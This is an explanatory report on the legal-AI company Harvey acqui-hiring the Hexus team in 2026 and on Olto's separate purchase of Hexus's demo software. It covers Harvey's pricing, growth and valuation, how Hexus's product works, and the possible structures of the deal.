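# Harvey's Acquisition of Hexus

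## Harvey and Hexus before the deal

Harvey is a San Francisco company that sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments. In January 2026 it made its first acquisition, Hexus, a startup of about four people whose software turns a screen recording into a product demo or user guide. The engineers joined Harvey, and in March another company, Olto, announced that it had acquired the software.

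Harvey (2026) announced the purchase on 21 January in a short post. Trade coverage such as Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey ‘Acqui-hires’ Hexus for ‘Incredible Technical Experience’* called it an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly for its employees rather than its product or customers. The relative size of the two companies makes that reading plausible. Harvey had by then raised about a billion dollars from investors, while Hexus had reportedly raised $1.6 million.

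### What Harvey sells and how it charges

Harvey's software reads, searches and drafts legal documents. The company sells it to law firms and to in-house legal teams, the lawyers a company employs to do its own legal work. Sternlicht (2025), in *Harvey raises $300 million at $5 billion valuation*, listed the legal departments of the investment firm KKR and the accounting group PwC as customers, along with large law firms such as Paul, Weiss.

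Harvey relies on language models from other companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and adds legal data and workflows that lawyers on its staff help to design. It once had its own legal model, but dropped it after general-purpose models began to beat it on Harvey's own test of legal tasks, according to *Harvey*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. *Legal AI startup Harvey lands fresh $300 million in Sequoia-led round* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that critics used to dismiss companies in this position as "GPT-wrappers", thin layers over somebody else's model. This reliance matters for the Hexus deal because the software around the models is most of what Harvey can improve itself, and improving it takes engineers.

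*Harvey* (Maxwell, 2025) divides the product into four parts. Assistant answers questions about a batch of documents and drafts new ones. Knowledge searches legal and regulatory sources and cites what it finds. Workflows lets a firm build, without writing code, multi-step procedures that its lawyers can reuse. Vault holds up to 10,000 documents for a single project.

Suppose a retailer is about to buy a rival, and one of its lawyers has to find out which of the rival's 800 shop leases the landlords could end early. The lawyer uploads the leases to Vault, which fills in a table with a row for each lease and a column for each fact the lawyer wants, such as the start date, the governing law or the termination clause. The lawyer can then sort by the termination column and open only the leases that look risky. According to Maxwell, Vault's success rate at finding key terms is "up to 97%". That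 figure is a maximum and doesn't show how well Vault does on an average lease, so the lawyer still has to check the results.

Harvey charges by the seat, so a customer pays for each person who has access, regardless of how much that person uses it. Law360's *Harvey Sticks With Seat-Based Pricing Amid Usage Debate* reported that the company was keeping this method while others in the business argued over charging by use. These subscriptions count toward annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions a company has under contract at a given moment. A new one-year contract counts in full, even if the customer has paid for only a month.

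Harvey publishes no prices, so the cost of a seat is hard to establish. Sacra gives a starting price of $1,200 per lawyer a month, with a 12-month commitment and a minimum of roughly 20 seats. On those terms, the smallest contract would be worth about $288,000 a year. But Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Hits $190m ARR + Building ‘Memory’ Personalisation* (2026) reports that Harvey said it had $190 million in ARR and 1,000 clients, an average of $190,000 per client. Since that average is below the smallest contract, Harvey must often negotiate a lower price or a smaller minimum.

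Two of Harvey's competitors have questioned the figure of $1,200 per seat a month. Bind, which sells contract software, traces it to an April 2024 report that put the price at about $1,200 per seat a year. LEGALFLY's *Harvey AI pricing* cites a calculator that Harvey offers to in-house teams, which implies $288 to $500 per legal employee a month, though it also relays one buyer's account of a $1,200 monthly quote. Both firms have an interest in making Harvey look expensive or evasive, but the arithmetic suggests that many customers pay well under $1,200 a month.

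### From two roommates to an $8 billion valuation

Gabriel Pereyra and Winston Weinberg started Harvey in 2022 while they were roommates in a San Francisco apartment, according to *From Roommates to Billionaires* (Ambrogi, 2026). Weinberg was a first-year litigation associate at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, and Pereyra had worked on AI research at Google and Meta. Pereyra showed Weinberg GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, and they set up a test.

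Harvey's founders took 100 questions about landlord and tenant law from a legal advice forum on Reddit and had GPT-3 answer them. Without mentioning AI, they showed the answers to three landlord and tenant lawyers and asked the lawyers whether they would send each one to a client unchanged. Maxwell reports that 86 of the 100 passed. The trial was small and limited to one area of law, and the founders wanted it to succeed. They used the result in a cold email to OpenAI's general counsel, which led to a meeting with OpenAI's leadership on 4 July 2022 and to one of the first investments by the OpenAI Startup Fund. Sequoia Capital led a further round of $21 million in April 2023.

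After raising money, Harvey began to win customers. The first large one was Allen & Overy, a London law firm that announced in early 2023 that it was giving the tool to its 3,500 lawyers. At the time, Weinberg sold Harvey by demonstrating it live on the prospect's own work. For a litigator, he would download the lawyer's latest brief from PACER, the public database of US federal court filings, and have Harvey draft the counter-arguments. In LawNext's *Harvey Cofounders Answer Tough Questions in Reddit AMA* (2025), he recalls that litigators read every word on the screen, and that this was clearly risky because they would immediately notice anything Harvey made up.

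Harvey grew quickly from 2024 on. Goldman reports that it went from 40 customers to 235 that year. In February 2025, Weinberg expected ARR to pass $100 million in about eight months. It took less than six, and Pereyra and Weinberg (2025) reported the milestone on 4 August in *Harvey's Three Year Anniversary*. *Harvey at $195M ARR*, which Asplund (2026) wrote for Sacra, gives an outside estimate for the end of 2025 that can be compared with the company's own number.

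| When | Customers | Staff | ARR | Latest valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 235 | – | over $50 million | $3 billion | Goldman |
| June 2025 | 337 | over 340 | over $75 million (April) | $5 billion | Sternlicht; Maxwell |
| August 2025 | over 500 | 350 | over $100 million | $5 billion | Pereyra and Weinberg |
| Turn of 2025–26 | over 1,000 | over 500 | $190 million (Harvey); $195 million (Sacra) | $8 billion | Artificial Lawyer; Asplund |

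Harvey reported the $190 million figure, and Sacra estimated $195 million, a difference of less than 3%. Harvey's figure is the better one to use because Harvey can count contracts that Sacra has to infer, though it warrants the usual caution about self-reported numbers.

ARR does not measure costs. When Harvey passed $100 million in ARR, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Reaches $100m ARR + 42% of AmLaw 100* judged that its investors did not expect a profit any time soon and cared mainly about growth. Seat-based ARR does not measure use either. A law firm that buys 300 seats and leaves half of them idle adds as much to the total as one whose lawyers use all 300 every day, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. A dispute over use in December 2025 therefore mattered. During the question session on Reddit, participants asked the founders about a claim, made by someone who said they had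 worked at Harvey, that few customers' lawyers used the product much. Weinberg doubted that the person had ever worked there, and cited renewal rates and daily use. Pereyra added that 80 to 90% of users at some early customers were active each month, but this was a favourable sample, and the exchange did little to settle the dispute.

About two-fifths of Harvey's revenue came from companies rather than law firms. Weinberg put the corporate share at 41% in an interview on 8 January 2026, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Harvey CEO Winston Weinberg on expanding beyond big law* (2026). The figure is second-hand but looks sound, since Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*, from an interview with Weinberg the following June, gives 42%. Applied to Harvey's ARR, that share comes to about $78 million a year at the time of the deal. In-house teams at Fortune 500 companies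 were the fastest-growing part of the corporate business. Law firms remained Harvey's main customers. Harvey (2025) counted more than half of the Am Law 100, the hundred US firms with the highest revenue, as users.

Harvey raised money three times in 2025 as it grew. Sequoia led a $300 million round in February at a valuation of $3 billion, double that of the previous July. Kleiner Perkins and Coatue led another $300 million round in June at $5 billion, and Andreessen Horowitz led a $160 million round in December at $8 billion. A valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price investors paid for new shares. If the $8 billion includes the new money, as such figures often do, the December investors bought 2% of Harvey, and the valuation assumes that the other 98% would sell at the same price per share. The valuation matters to an acquired engineer if part of the offer is in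 Harvey shares, because it shows what investors last thought those shares were worth.

Harvey's December valuation was about 41 times its ARR, based on Sacra's revenue estimate. Asked on Reddit to defend it, Weinberg answered, "We need to earn that valuation everyday", then argued from the size of the market. There are roughly 10 million legal professionals in the world, and Harvey served a single-digit percentage of them. Spending on legal technology was about $30 billion a year, against $1 trillion for all legal services. For his argument to hold, that 3% share must rise a great deal, and Harvey must keep a good part of the increase even as its own suppliers build legal tools. Investors were evidently still willing to back the company. Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that they valued it at $11 billion in March 2026.

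Much of the money was for hiring. In June 2025 Harvey had about 340 employees and planned to double that number, and by the turn of the year it was roughly halfway there. In Legal IT Insider's *Harvey raises $160m at $8bn valuation + launches Shared Spaces* (2025), Weinberg says that much of the December round would go to recruiting in new countries, and that meeting customers' requests for models built around their own firms would also require research and computing power. Siva Gurumurthy, who had worked at Motive, Twitter, Yahoo and IBM, joined in May 2025 as Harvey's first chief technology officer. Gurumurthy later spoke for the company in the Hexus announcement.

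### Hexus

Sakshi Pratap founded Hexus and ran it as chief executive, after engineering jobs at Google, Oracle and Walmart. The other person Harvey named was Kunal Baweja, a founding engineer. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey acquires Hexus and says ‘we are open to more intentional acquisitions’* lists X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit as Baweja's earlier employers. Gurumurthy also worked at Twitter, which is a possible connection, though Harvey did not mention one.

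Hexus sold to marketing, sales and customer-support staff at other software companies, who need to show people how a product works. Its business had nothing to do with law. In a job advertisement, Hexus' *Senior Product Engineer*, the company placed itself in "product-led growth", a strategy of winning customers by making a product easy to try. The advertisement is a fair guide to the team's skills. The job required at least five years of front-end development, meaning work on the part of a program that users see and click, and some familiarity with AI models for text, speech and images. The engineer would build editing tools and work closely with the founders.

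In its announcement, Harvey named Hexus's investors as Pear VC, which specialises in very young companies, and Liquid 2 Ventures. The amount raised is less certain. Artificial Lawyer reported it as $1.6 million, with the qualifier "it's understood". A startup database entry, VCBacked's *Hexus* (2023), gives the same sum and describes it as a pre-seed round, usually the first money a startup takes from professional investors. Both may well draw on the same original report, so their agreement adds little evidence. But the amount is ordinary for a company at that stage, and there is no conflicting figure.

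VCBacked dates the round to November 2023, which is the best evidence of the company's age and makes Hexus at least two years old when Harvey bought it. The database lists no later round. If it is complete, Hexus operated for more than two years on $1.6 million and customer revenue. For four people over 26 months, the $1.6 million comes to about $185,000 per person a year to cover salaries, computing and everything else. That could have been enough, especially with two of the four in India, but it would not have left much for growth.

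Harvey and Hexus were fairly close in age but very different in size. Harvey was about three and a half years old and had raised around $1.02 billion, some 640 times as much as Hexus. That total adds the European investor EQT's €50 million and the December round to the $806 million that Maxwell counts up to July 2025. Harvey's subscriptions brought in the equivalent of Hexus's entire reported funding roughly every three days.

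Harvey grew from 350 people in August 2025 to more than 500 around the end of the year, or about 30 a month. At that pace it could recruit four people in about four days, so it hardly needed to buy a company to get them. Explaining the purchase to Artificial Lawyer, Weinberg said the four had "strong experience building for enterprise", meaning large organisations, and that Harvey wanted this experience as it took on more in-house legal teams, above all in heavily regulated industries.

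## How Hexus turns a recorded screen into demos and guides

Before joining Harvey, the Hexus engineers worked on a problem common to software companies. When a company changes its product, its screenshots, videos and help pages may no longer match what customers see. If it renames a menu item, for example, a new user following an old guide may look for a name that no longer appears.

Replacing this material takes time and money. In *How to Keep Product Demos Up to Date*, Marcotullio puts a professionally edited product video at $1,000 to $3,000 per finished minute and says the company pays again when the product changes. Marcotullio was writing for Navattic, which sells demo software and benefits if video looks expensive. But Willison (2022), a programmer with no demo software to sell, explains in *Automating screenshots for the Datasette documentation using shot-scraper* that screenshots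 in documentation go out of date so easily that he wrote a program to retake them.

The best measurements of outdated documentation cover text rather than images. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) reports that 28.9% of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had documentation with at least one outdated reference to the code. The researchers' tool extracts the names of code elements from the documentation and looks for each one in two versions of the code, the one from when someone last updated the documentation and the current one. A name found only in the older version is probably outdated. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) applied the method to projects' whole histories. Most of the popular projects had contained an outdated reference at some point, and it usually stayed there for years.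 The researchers suspected that text inside images goes out of date more often because images take more effort to update, but they left that for later work.

### From a recording to a published guide

Suppose a company sells expense software, and its support team wants to show managers how to approve a claim. A support worker installs the Hexus extension for the Chrome browser and presses "Start Capture". The worker then opens the list of claims, selects a $412 hotel bill from an employee called Dana Ruiz, checks the receipt and clicks "Approve". According to Hexus's Chrome Web Store listing, the extension can capture screens as images, as video or as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a page. If the worker captures images, the result is a series of screens, one for each step, which Hexus calls a flow.

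Next, Hexus's AI drafts a caption for each step and can read the captions aloud in a synthetic voice. In the comments on Product Hunt's *Hexus AI*, co-founder Shambhavi Mahajan said that customers can also set a glossary, a tone and a visual style. The expense company could use the glossary to ensure that every guide uses "claim" instead of "report".

The worker then edits the draft. The AI may have written "Click Approve", which leaves out the reason for looking at the receipt, so the worker changes it to "Check that the receipt matches the amount, then click Approve". Dana's name shouldn't appear in a public guide, so the worker can remove it before recording with Hexus's separate content editor, which hides or replaces text on a live web page. Other tools translate the guide or add a synthetic presenter and background music.

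The worker can turn this one recording into an interactive demo, a clickable imitation of a software product that a viewer can try without an account. A manager who opens it sees the list of claims, clicks the highlighted hotel bill and moves to the next screen. Clicking "Approve" doesn't trigger a payment, because the demo has no connection to the real expense system. The same recording can also become a narrated video, a written guide with pictures, a blog post or a newsletter. Hexus can also turn an existing video into a flow.

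To publish the demo, the worker pastes its web address into a help page. GitBook, which hosts documentation, displays a Hexus address as a working demo, and Mahajan said Notion pages can also hold one. Hexus then tracks views, visitors, engagement, completion rate and conversions, which are viewers who take an action the company wants, such as signing up. The completion rate can understate how useful a guide is. If 200 managers open the guide and 60 reach the end, the rate is 30%, even if some of the others found their answer at the third step and left.

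Six months later, the expense company renames the button "Approve and pay". How much work this creates depends mostly on how the worker captured the screen.

### Screenshots and HTML capture

If the "Approve" button in a screenshot gets a new label, the worker has to delete that step and record a new one, because the word is part of the picture. Hexus allows this without redoing the whole flow. HTML capture copies the code of a web page, so the worker can edit its text and data in a demo, for example by selecting the old label and typing the new one. If the button appears on 20 captured screens, a bulk editor such as Navattic's can change them all at once.

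With either method, the worker still has to correct the caption and the voiceover, which both refer to "Approve". A demo that Hexus hosts should show the correction wherever the company has embedded it, but a video file or PDF that someone has already downloaded will stay wrong.

Hexus also advertised a way to avoid this work. Its SourceForge description includes the line "Auto-update with product changes", and its price list has a feature called Auto-Refresh. Neither explains how the software detects a change or whether a person checks the result, so it is unclear how much maintenance the feature saves.

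HTML capture makes other changes easier. A salesperson can translate the captured page, change its colours or replace Dana's hotel bill with an expense from the prospect's industry. But Reprise's *HTML Demos vs. Interactive Demos* explains that most HTML capture tools imitate a product without its underlying functions. If the worker changes the hotel bill from $412 to $512, they also have to change the total at the bottom of the page by hand. And if the expense company adds a second approver and a new screen, the worker has to capture that screen whichever method they used.

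Copying a page is also less reliable than taking a screenshot of it. Supademo's *Guided HTML Demos*, the instructions for a competing tool, warns that capture works only for web applications and may fail on pages with many images or embedded video. Complicated styling can slow the capture or make it stall. To record a drop-down menu, the user has to pause, open the menu and capture it by hand. Hexus's recorder may handle some of these cases better, but it has to copy the same kinds of page.

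Screenshots work for anything that appears on a screen, including phone apps, desktop programs and designs for products that don't exist yet. Chandrasekaran, in *Screen Capture vs. HTML Capture*, adds that they load quickly and that a company can make them from old videos. But the viewer has to follow a fixed path and can't scroll beyond what the recording shows. Screenshot demos may also adapt badly to a phone, where a full desktop screen shrinks to fit.

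Sellers disagree about whether HTML or screenshot demos are easier to maintain. Graub (2025), in *Why to use screenshot/video based demos over HTML*, considers HTML demos harder to update, while Marcotullio considers them far easier. Each recommends the format their own company favours. They may also have different changes in mind. HTML is clearly better for renaming a button, but a redesigned product has to be captured again in either format, and screenshots are quicker to take.

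### Launch, prices and complaints

Hexus had users well before it had much publicity. ExtPose, a site that tracks browser extensions, has reviews of Hexus from September 2023, two months before the reported funding round. Almost all the reviews are enthusiastic, but four of the first ones arrived on the same day, so Hexus probably asked people to write them.

Hexus had its main public launch on 22 August 2024 on Product Hunt, a website where members vote on new products. It finished third that day, with 693 votes and 172 comments, according to hunted.space's *Hexus AI*. The launch got attention, but these figures don't measure how many people went on to use the product, and some of the comments came from Hexus itself. At least six people identified themselves on the site as founders or staff, so the company may have been larger in 2024 than the team of about four that Harvey hired.

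When a commenter asked for early engagement figures during the launch, Mahajan answered on Product Hunt that customers saved about 90% of the time they spent creating and maintaining content, and saw three to five times more engagement. These are the company's own claims, and no published study supports them. A 90% saving is plausible for someone who used to edit video by hand, but much less so for someone who used to paste screenshots into a document. Mahajan didn't say how customers had made their content before, or what the engagement was compared with.

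*Hexus AI* (2024), an entry in the software directory Creati.ai, has the fullest price list. The directory copied the list from Hexus, and the two paid prices match those a competitor reported.

| Plan | Monthly price | Users | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Free | 1 | Up to 3 flows, screenshots, the user's own voice |
| Starter | $49 | 1 | Unlimited screenshots, video capture, HTML editor, AI text and voiceover |
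| Growth | $499 | 5 | Auto-Refresh, personalised demos, advanced analytics, links to HubSpot and Slack |
| Enterprise | Not stated | Not stated | Translation, custom branding, single sign-on, extra security |

Supademo, a competitor that charged $200 a month for five people, criticized the jump from Hexus's $49 Starter plan to its $499 Growth plan. Supademo had an interest in winning Hexus's customers, but its arithmetic is right. Starter covered one person and Growth covered five, with no plan in between for a team of two. At full price, about 31 Growth customers would have brought in $185,000 a year, roughly Hexus's funding divided among four employees.

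Supademo also said in 2025 that Hexus lacked translation and HTML capture. The price list includes translation on the Enterprise plan, and the Chrome listing, dated April 2026, advertises both features. Supademo was therefore either wrong about translation or working from an older version, and it may have been right about HTML capture at the time.

Users have reported a few problems with Hexus. The most serious complaint, preserved on hunted.space, came from someone at the launch who recorded a flow and saw the extension count five steps, but found none of them in the preview or the editor. Another person wrote on Product Hunt that the screen in Hexus's own demo moved too fast to follow. Chief executive Sakshi Pratap replied that customers could adjust the timing of each step, though this doesn't help someone watching a badly timed demo. A third noticed that icons on Hexus's website displayed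 incorrectly on a phone, and Supademo also reported distorted text and images in demos on mobile devices. The reviewer quoted in G2's *Hexus Pricing Overview* liked the free plan but had to delete old flows to stay within its limit of three.

Hexus remained small. The April 2026 listing shows 791 users of its extension, which Olto kept running after it bought the software. That number includes only people who installed the extension to make demos or guides, since viewers don't need it, and some of them may have stopped using it. On 18 December 2025, about five weeks before Harvey's announcement, Hexus launched a tool for making landing pages, the pages a visitor reaches from an advert or a link. Pratap presented it on Product Hunt's *Hexus Pages* as a way to build them without developers or designers.

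### Competitors and the skills behind the product

Hexus entered a crowded market for interactive demos. Its competitors Arcade, Navattic and Supademo all now offer HTML capture, although Supademo lists it only on the more expensive Supademo and Arcade plans. Navattic specializes in HTML, and Arcade's own guide, *Best Interactive Demo Software in 2026*, ranks it first for large companies that need a full copy of their product. Navattic also lets customers edit a demo by giving instructions to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, though the assistant can't take new captures. Supademo competes on price, and its free plan includes five demos, compared with three flows at Hexus and one demo at Navattic. Hexus stood out for the range of material it could make from one recording, a strength that Supademo conceded. Even so, Hexus did not become well known, and it has one review on Product Hunt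 compared with Arcade's 60.

The product was still hard to build, especially for a team this size. The extension has to work on web pages whose code the Hexus engineers have never seen. The editor has to let someone who can't program move steps, replace text and preview the result. The software also has to keep captions, speech and images aligned as it turns one recording into a video or a written guide. Rama Narasimhan, one of the engineers, said at the launch that much of the work had gone into making the AI's captions and voiceovers relevant and converting recordings between formats.

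The Enterprise plan is the most concrete sign of the "experience building for enterprise" that Weinberg cited. It includes separate workspaces, security controls and single sign-on, which lets employees log in with their company account. Large companies often require these features before they buy, and the features take time to build well. The price list doesn't show how many large companies paid for them.

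Hexus's engineers came to Harvey with experience of browser extensions, editing tools, and AI-generated text and speech, but not of legal software for tasks such as searching case law or comparing contracts.

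## What Harvey took and what went to Olto

Harvey and Olto announced their parts of the deal separately. On 21 January 2026, Harvey wrote that Hexus "is joining Harvey" and described the team but did not say what would happen to the software or the customers. On 12 March, Olto announced that it had acquired the software and mentioned neither Harvey nor the engineers. Most of the remaining details come from interviews that Harvey's executives gave the legal trade press in late January and from a notice that Harvey's law firm published on 5 March.

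### Four people in two countries

Harvey said in its statement that the Hexus team would join its San Francisco office, but Artificial Lawyer reported on 26 January that two people would join there and two more would join Harvey in India the following month. Artificial Lawyer's account is probably right, because Harvey's chief operating officer, Katie Burke, told Legal IT Insider that the purchase was a chance to "build talent in San Francisco and India".

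Harvey named only Sakshi Pratap and Kunal Baweja. They are presumably the two in San Francisco, though Harvey didn't say so. Shambhavi Mahajan and Rama Narasimhan, who answered questions for Hexus at its 2024 launch, don't appear in any of the announcements. They may be the two in India, or they may have left before the deal. Harvey didn't say whether anyone else still worked at Hexus, which seems to have had at least six people in 2024.

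The deal seems to have interrupted a working business. Hexus had launched its landing-page tool five weeks before the announcement, and customers were still posting reviews at the end of December. The move was complete or nearly complete by 5 March, since Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey, wrote that Hexus had joined the company.

### The reasons Harvey gave

Three Harvey executives explained the purchase, and none gave the demo software as a reason. Chief executive Winston Weinberg cited the team's "incredible technical experience" and its background in building for large organisations. Chief technology officer Siva Gurumurthy said that Harvey was already hiring engineers in San Francisco, New York, Toronto and Bengaluru, but was growing so fast that it also kept looking for exceptional people elsewhere. Gurumurthy praised Pratap and Baweja for their technical skill,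 their understanding of enterprise products and their "customer-centric mindset". This praise could apply to almost any new engineer, so it explains little about why Harvey chose them.

Burke told Legal IT Insider that the Hexus engineers had focused on the kind of tools people use every day in their personal lives, and that Harvey wanted more of that in its own software. This describes the engineers' earlier jobs at companies such as Google, X and Reddit better than it describes Hexus, which sold only to businesses. But Hexus's product had to be easy enough for marketers and support staff who had never edited a video, and lawyers are also busy and have little patience for training.

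Burke expected the engineers to start with in-house legal teams and move on to other parts of the business later. She said senior engineers who enjoy that kind of problem are rare, which is the closest any of the three came to explaining why Harvey bought a company instead of advertising four jobs. The explanation is incomplete, because the Hexus engineers had no record of working on legal problems and Burke could so far vouch only for their interest in the field.

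Burke also said that Harvey was looking for "product tuck-ins and also talent tuck-ins", meaning small purchases that it could fold into its existing business. Weinberg said the deal was an early sign that Harvey was open to more purchases "for the right talent and opportunity". Artificial Lawyer guessed that any later deals would bring in people to build the features Harvey wanted, rather than features that others had built, though Burke had said Harvey was looking for both.

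### The Bengaluru office

Two of the engineers would work in India, almost certainly in Bengaluru, the only Indian city on Gurumurthy's list of hiring locations. Artificial Lawyer didn't name the city. Harvey's office there was very new. On 10 July 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that the office would open "later this year" for engineering, sales and operations staff.

Harvey does not seem to have published an exact opening date, but later reports narrow it down. Gopalakrishnan, who interviewed Weinberg and Gurumurthy for *India Business Law Journal*, wrote that Harvey was still setting up the office. The interview is undated, but Gopalakrishnan mentions an Indian law firm's adoption of Harvey in September 2025 and gives Harvey's valuation as $5 billion, which changed in December, so the article must come from the autumn or early winter. Legal IT Insider wrote in January 2026 that the office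 had opened "last year". On 19 March, Lee (2026) wrote in *Legal AI start-up Harvey opens Singapore office* that Harvey had expanded to Bengaluru and Sydney over the previous six months.

If all of these are right, the office opened between late September and the end of December 2025, most likely after September. A company can date an office's opening from the lease, the first hire or the launch party, so a more exact date might not mean much. The two Hexus engineers were due in February, when the office was at most about five months old.

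The new Bengaluru office suited the two engineers. Harvey's plan in July had included sales and operations, but Weinberg told Gopalakrishnan that the office would start with engineering, product and design. Gurumurthy, who had built teams in India before and had been a key figure in the decision to open there, would lead it. Gurumurthy said the engineers in Bengaluru would work on important projects for customers everywhere, not only on features for India. Two engineers who already had close colleagues at headquarters would be useful there, although Harvey's executives never made this argument.

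### Olto takes over the software

Hexus's engineers were now at Harvey, so its software needed someone else to run it. Olto was already in the same business. Former Amazon executives Kintan Brahmbhatt and Jean-Baptiste Chaput founded it in San Francisco with an engineer, Pranav Midha. According to Digital Commerce 360, Olto raised $5.1 million in pre-seed funding, about three times what Hexus had reportedly raised.

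Olto's original product helps salespeople demonstrate software live. Suppose the company that sells expense software has a call with a hospital. The salesperson opens the real product, and Olto's browser extension covers the sample data with names, departments and claims that suit a hospital. One customer wrote on G2's *Olto Reviews* that preparing a demo used to take 4 to 12 hours and now took about one. Another complained that the substitute data takes a second or two to load, so a demo can look "glitchy" if the salesperson clicks too fast.

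Hexus is for times when no salesperson is present. After the call, the expense company can send the hospital's finance director a clickable demo to try alone. If the hospital buys the software, the company can give the hospital's staff guides made from the same kind of recording. Brahmbhatt said that Olto had looked for a product that customers used at all these stages. But the two products overlapped. Hexus had an editor for hiding data on live pages, and Olto's customers were writing about its product tours in 2025, well before the purchase. Olto therefore gained a stronger version of something it already had, along with video and written guides.

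According to its press release, Olto acquired Hexus's source code, intellectual property, infrastructure and plans for future features. The intellectual property covers the code and perhaps the name. The infrastructure matters most to existing customers, because a Hexus demo on a company's help page stops working if nobody runs the servers behind it. Brahmbhatt also called Olto the new steward of Hexus's customers, which implies that their contracts moved to Olto with the software.

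Olto told those customers that "nothing changes". It said they would not have to switch platforms or remake their demos, and that their integrations with other software would keep working. Olto also promised long-term support, without saying for how long, and made no promise about prices.

The browser extension gives some evidence that Olto has kept its word so far. The extension's Chrome Web Store listing still uses the Hexus name and offers interactive demos, video and HTML capture, but the contact is now Olto's support address. The listing shows an update on 15 April 2026, about five weeks after the announcement. Olto evidently controlled and was maintaining the extension by then, although the listing doesn't show how large the update was.

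The staff changed, and customers had valued them highly. G2 has combined the reviews of the two products, so answers about Hexus now appear under the question "What do you like best about Olto?" Of the 31 reviews, 14 mention Hexus by name, and 11 of those praise its team or its support. In April 2025, a designer introducing Hexus at a mid-sized company said that Pratap had handled the work and answered every question. Nine months later, Pratap was leaving for Harvey. Olto hasn't said whether anyone from Hexus came with the software. The latest of the 14 reviews is from 29 December 2025, so they don't show how good the support has been since.

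Adding features is another risk. Hexus customers had asked on G2 for a way to connect the product to their own programs and for better links to sales databases. To add these, Olto would have to work in code written by people who now work full-time at Harvey. Its engineers may manage this well, since they already build browser extensions that alter web pages, which must shorten the time they need to understand Hexus's.

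Brahmbhatt said that Hexus had strong adoption among teams "at enterprises", and Weinberg valued the engineers' experience of building for them. Yet 12 of the 14 reviewers who name Hexus worked at businesses with 50 employees or fewer, and the other two worked at mid-sized ones. The sample is small, and people at large companies may be less inclined to post reviews. Even so, the engineers' enterprise experience probably came as much from their earlier employers as from Hexus. Artificial Lawyer drew the same conclusion, citing their work at major companies.

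### Two ways to divide the company

The announcements leave open who sold the software to Olto. Their wording is the main evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Published by | Term for the deal | Details given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Harvey | Hexus "is joining Harvey" | The team, its office and its work for in-house lawyers |
| 26 January | Artificial Lawyer | "Acquisition", "acqui-hire" | Two people in San Francisco, two in India |
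| Late January | Legal IT Insider | "Acquisition" | Burke's and Weinberg's reasons |
| 5 March | Latham & Watkins | "Acquisitions", together with another startup, Lume | The lawyers involved, including one for intellectual property |
| 12 March | Olto | "Acquisition" | Codebase, infrastructure, intellectual property and roadmap |

Two legal routes fit these facts. One is that Harvey may have bought all the shares in Hexus. It would then have owned Hexus's assets, including the code and customer contracts, and taken on its debts. Harvey would have kept the engineers and sold the software to Olto.

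Alternatively, the team and the software may have gone to separate buyers from the start. Harvey would have hired the engineers, perhaps paying Hexus to agree to it, while Hexus kept the software and later sold it to Olto. That would have left Hexus with some cash, no product and few or no staff, and its owners would probably have closed it.

The difference mattered to customers mainly in the weeks between the two announcements. Suppose a software company had signed a one-year contract with Hexus in November 2025. If Harvey bought the shares, Hexus became part of Harvey, which had to keep the customer's demos online until Olto took over. If the sales were separate, Hexus was still independent but was losing its engineers. Either way, the customer dealt with Olto from March.

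The route also determines who received Olto's money. If Harvey had bought the whole company, the payment went to Harvey and reduced the net cost of the four engineers. If Hexus sold the software, the payment went to Hexus, and anything left after its debts went to its investors and shareholders.

The word "acquisition" is slight evidence that Harvey bought the whole company, especially coming from Latham, which worked on the deal. But lawyers also use the word for a purchase of assets, and a notice advertising a law firm's work doesn't have to be exact. Latham's mention of intellectual property advice doesn't settle the matter, because the notice covers Lume as well as Hexus, and a company that only hires a startup's engineers still needs to know what rights their old employer has over their work. Latham's remark that the deals would expand Harvey's "customer base" also covers both companies.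 Hexus's customers went to Olto, so the phrase fits Lume better, though Latham may not have meant it precisely.

Other details weakly suggest the opposite. Harvey never described the Hexus software as its own or told customers what would happen to it, though a new owner normally would. Brahmbhatt described finding Hexus after searching for a suitable product, but didn't mention buying it from Harvey. However, a company that planned to resell the software within weeks might also have kept quiet about it.

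The label "acqui-hire" doesn't identify the route either. It describes why a buyer wants a company, and buyers can get the people in several ways. Hutchinson (2026) warns that people often confuse acqui-hires with "pracquisitions", a newer type of deal that works very differently, and gives Meta's purchase of 49% of the AI company Scale AI as one example. There is no sign that Harvey took a partial stake like this in Hexus, and Olto's claim to the full codebase makes it unlikely.

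Harvey, Hexus and Olto have not published their agreements, and the public record does not show which route they used. It also does not show whether Harvey kept a licence to use any of the code, which Olto could have granted even if it owns all of it.

### The price, and a false report of $950 million

Neither Harvey nor Olto has disclosed what it paid. Olto probably paid a modest amount, at least in cash. Its only reported funding was the $5.1 million round, which it had planned to spend on engineers, product integrations and finding customers. Unless it had raised more since, it could not have spent many millions on Hexus, though it could have paid partly in its own shares. Harvey had far more money, so its finances don't help narrow down what it paid.

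An article on WebProNews, a technology news site, got the chief executive and the product wrong. It named somebody other than Pratap as chief executive and described the product as contract-management software, which stores a company's contracts and tracks their terms and deadlines. The article also gave a price of $950 million, which is not credible.

The $950 million price does not appear in the statements by Harvey, Latham or Olto, and Legal IT Insider, which interviewed two of Harvey's top executives about the deal, called Hexus "a very small company". At that price, Harvey would have paid about $240 million for each of the four people it hired, and nearly 600 times what investors had reportedly put into Hexus. The sum is about 93% of all the money Harvey had raised since 2022, some of which it had already spent. Harvey could in theory have paid in shares, but at its December valuation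 that would have meant giving Hexus's owners about 12% of the company.

The chief executive is easier to check. Harvey and Latham name Pratap as the founder, and Artificial Lawyer and Legal IT Insider call Pratap the chief executive. All four accounts depend to some extent on Harvey, but the designer's G2 review, which does not, places Pratap at Hexus long before the deal.

Hexus's customers wrote about walkthroughs, voiceovers and help articles, and the Chrome listing describes a screen-recording tool. Neither the customers nor the listing mentions contracts. Olto sells demo software to sales teams, so it would also have had little use for a contract-management program. Such a program would have been very useful to Harvey, which may be why the mistake is easy to believe.

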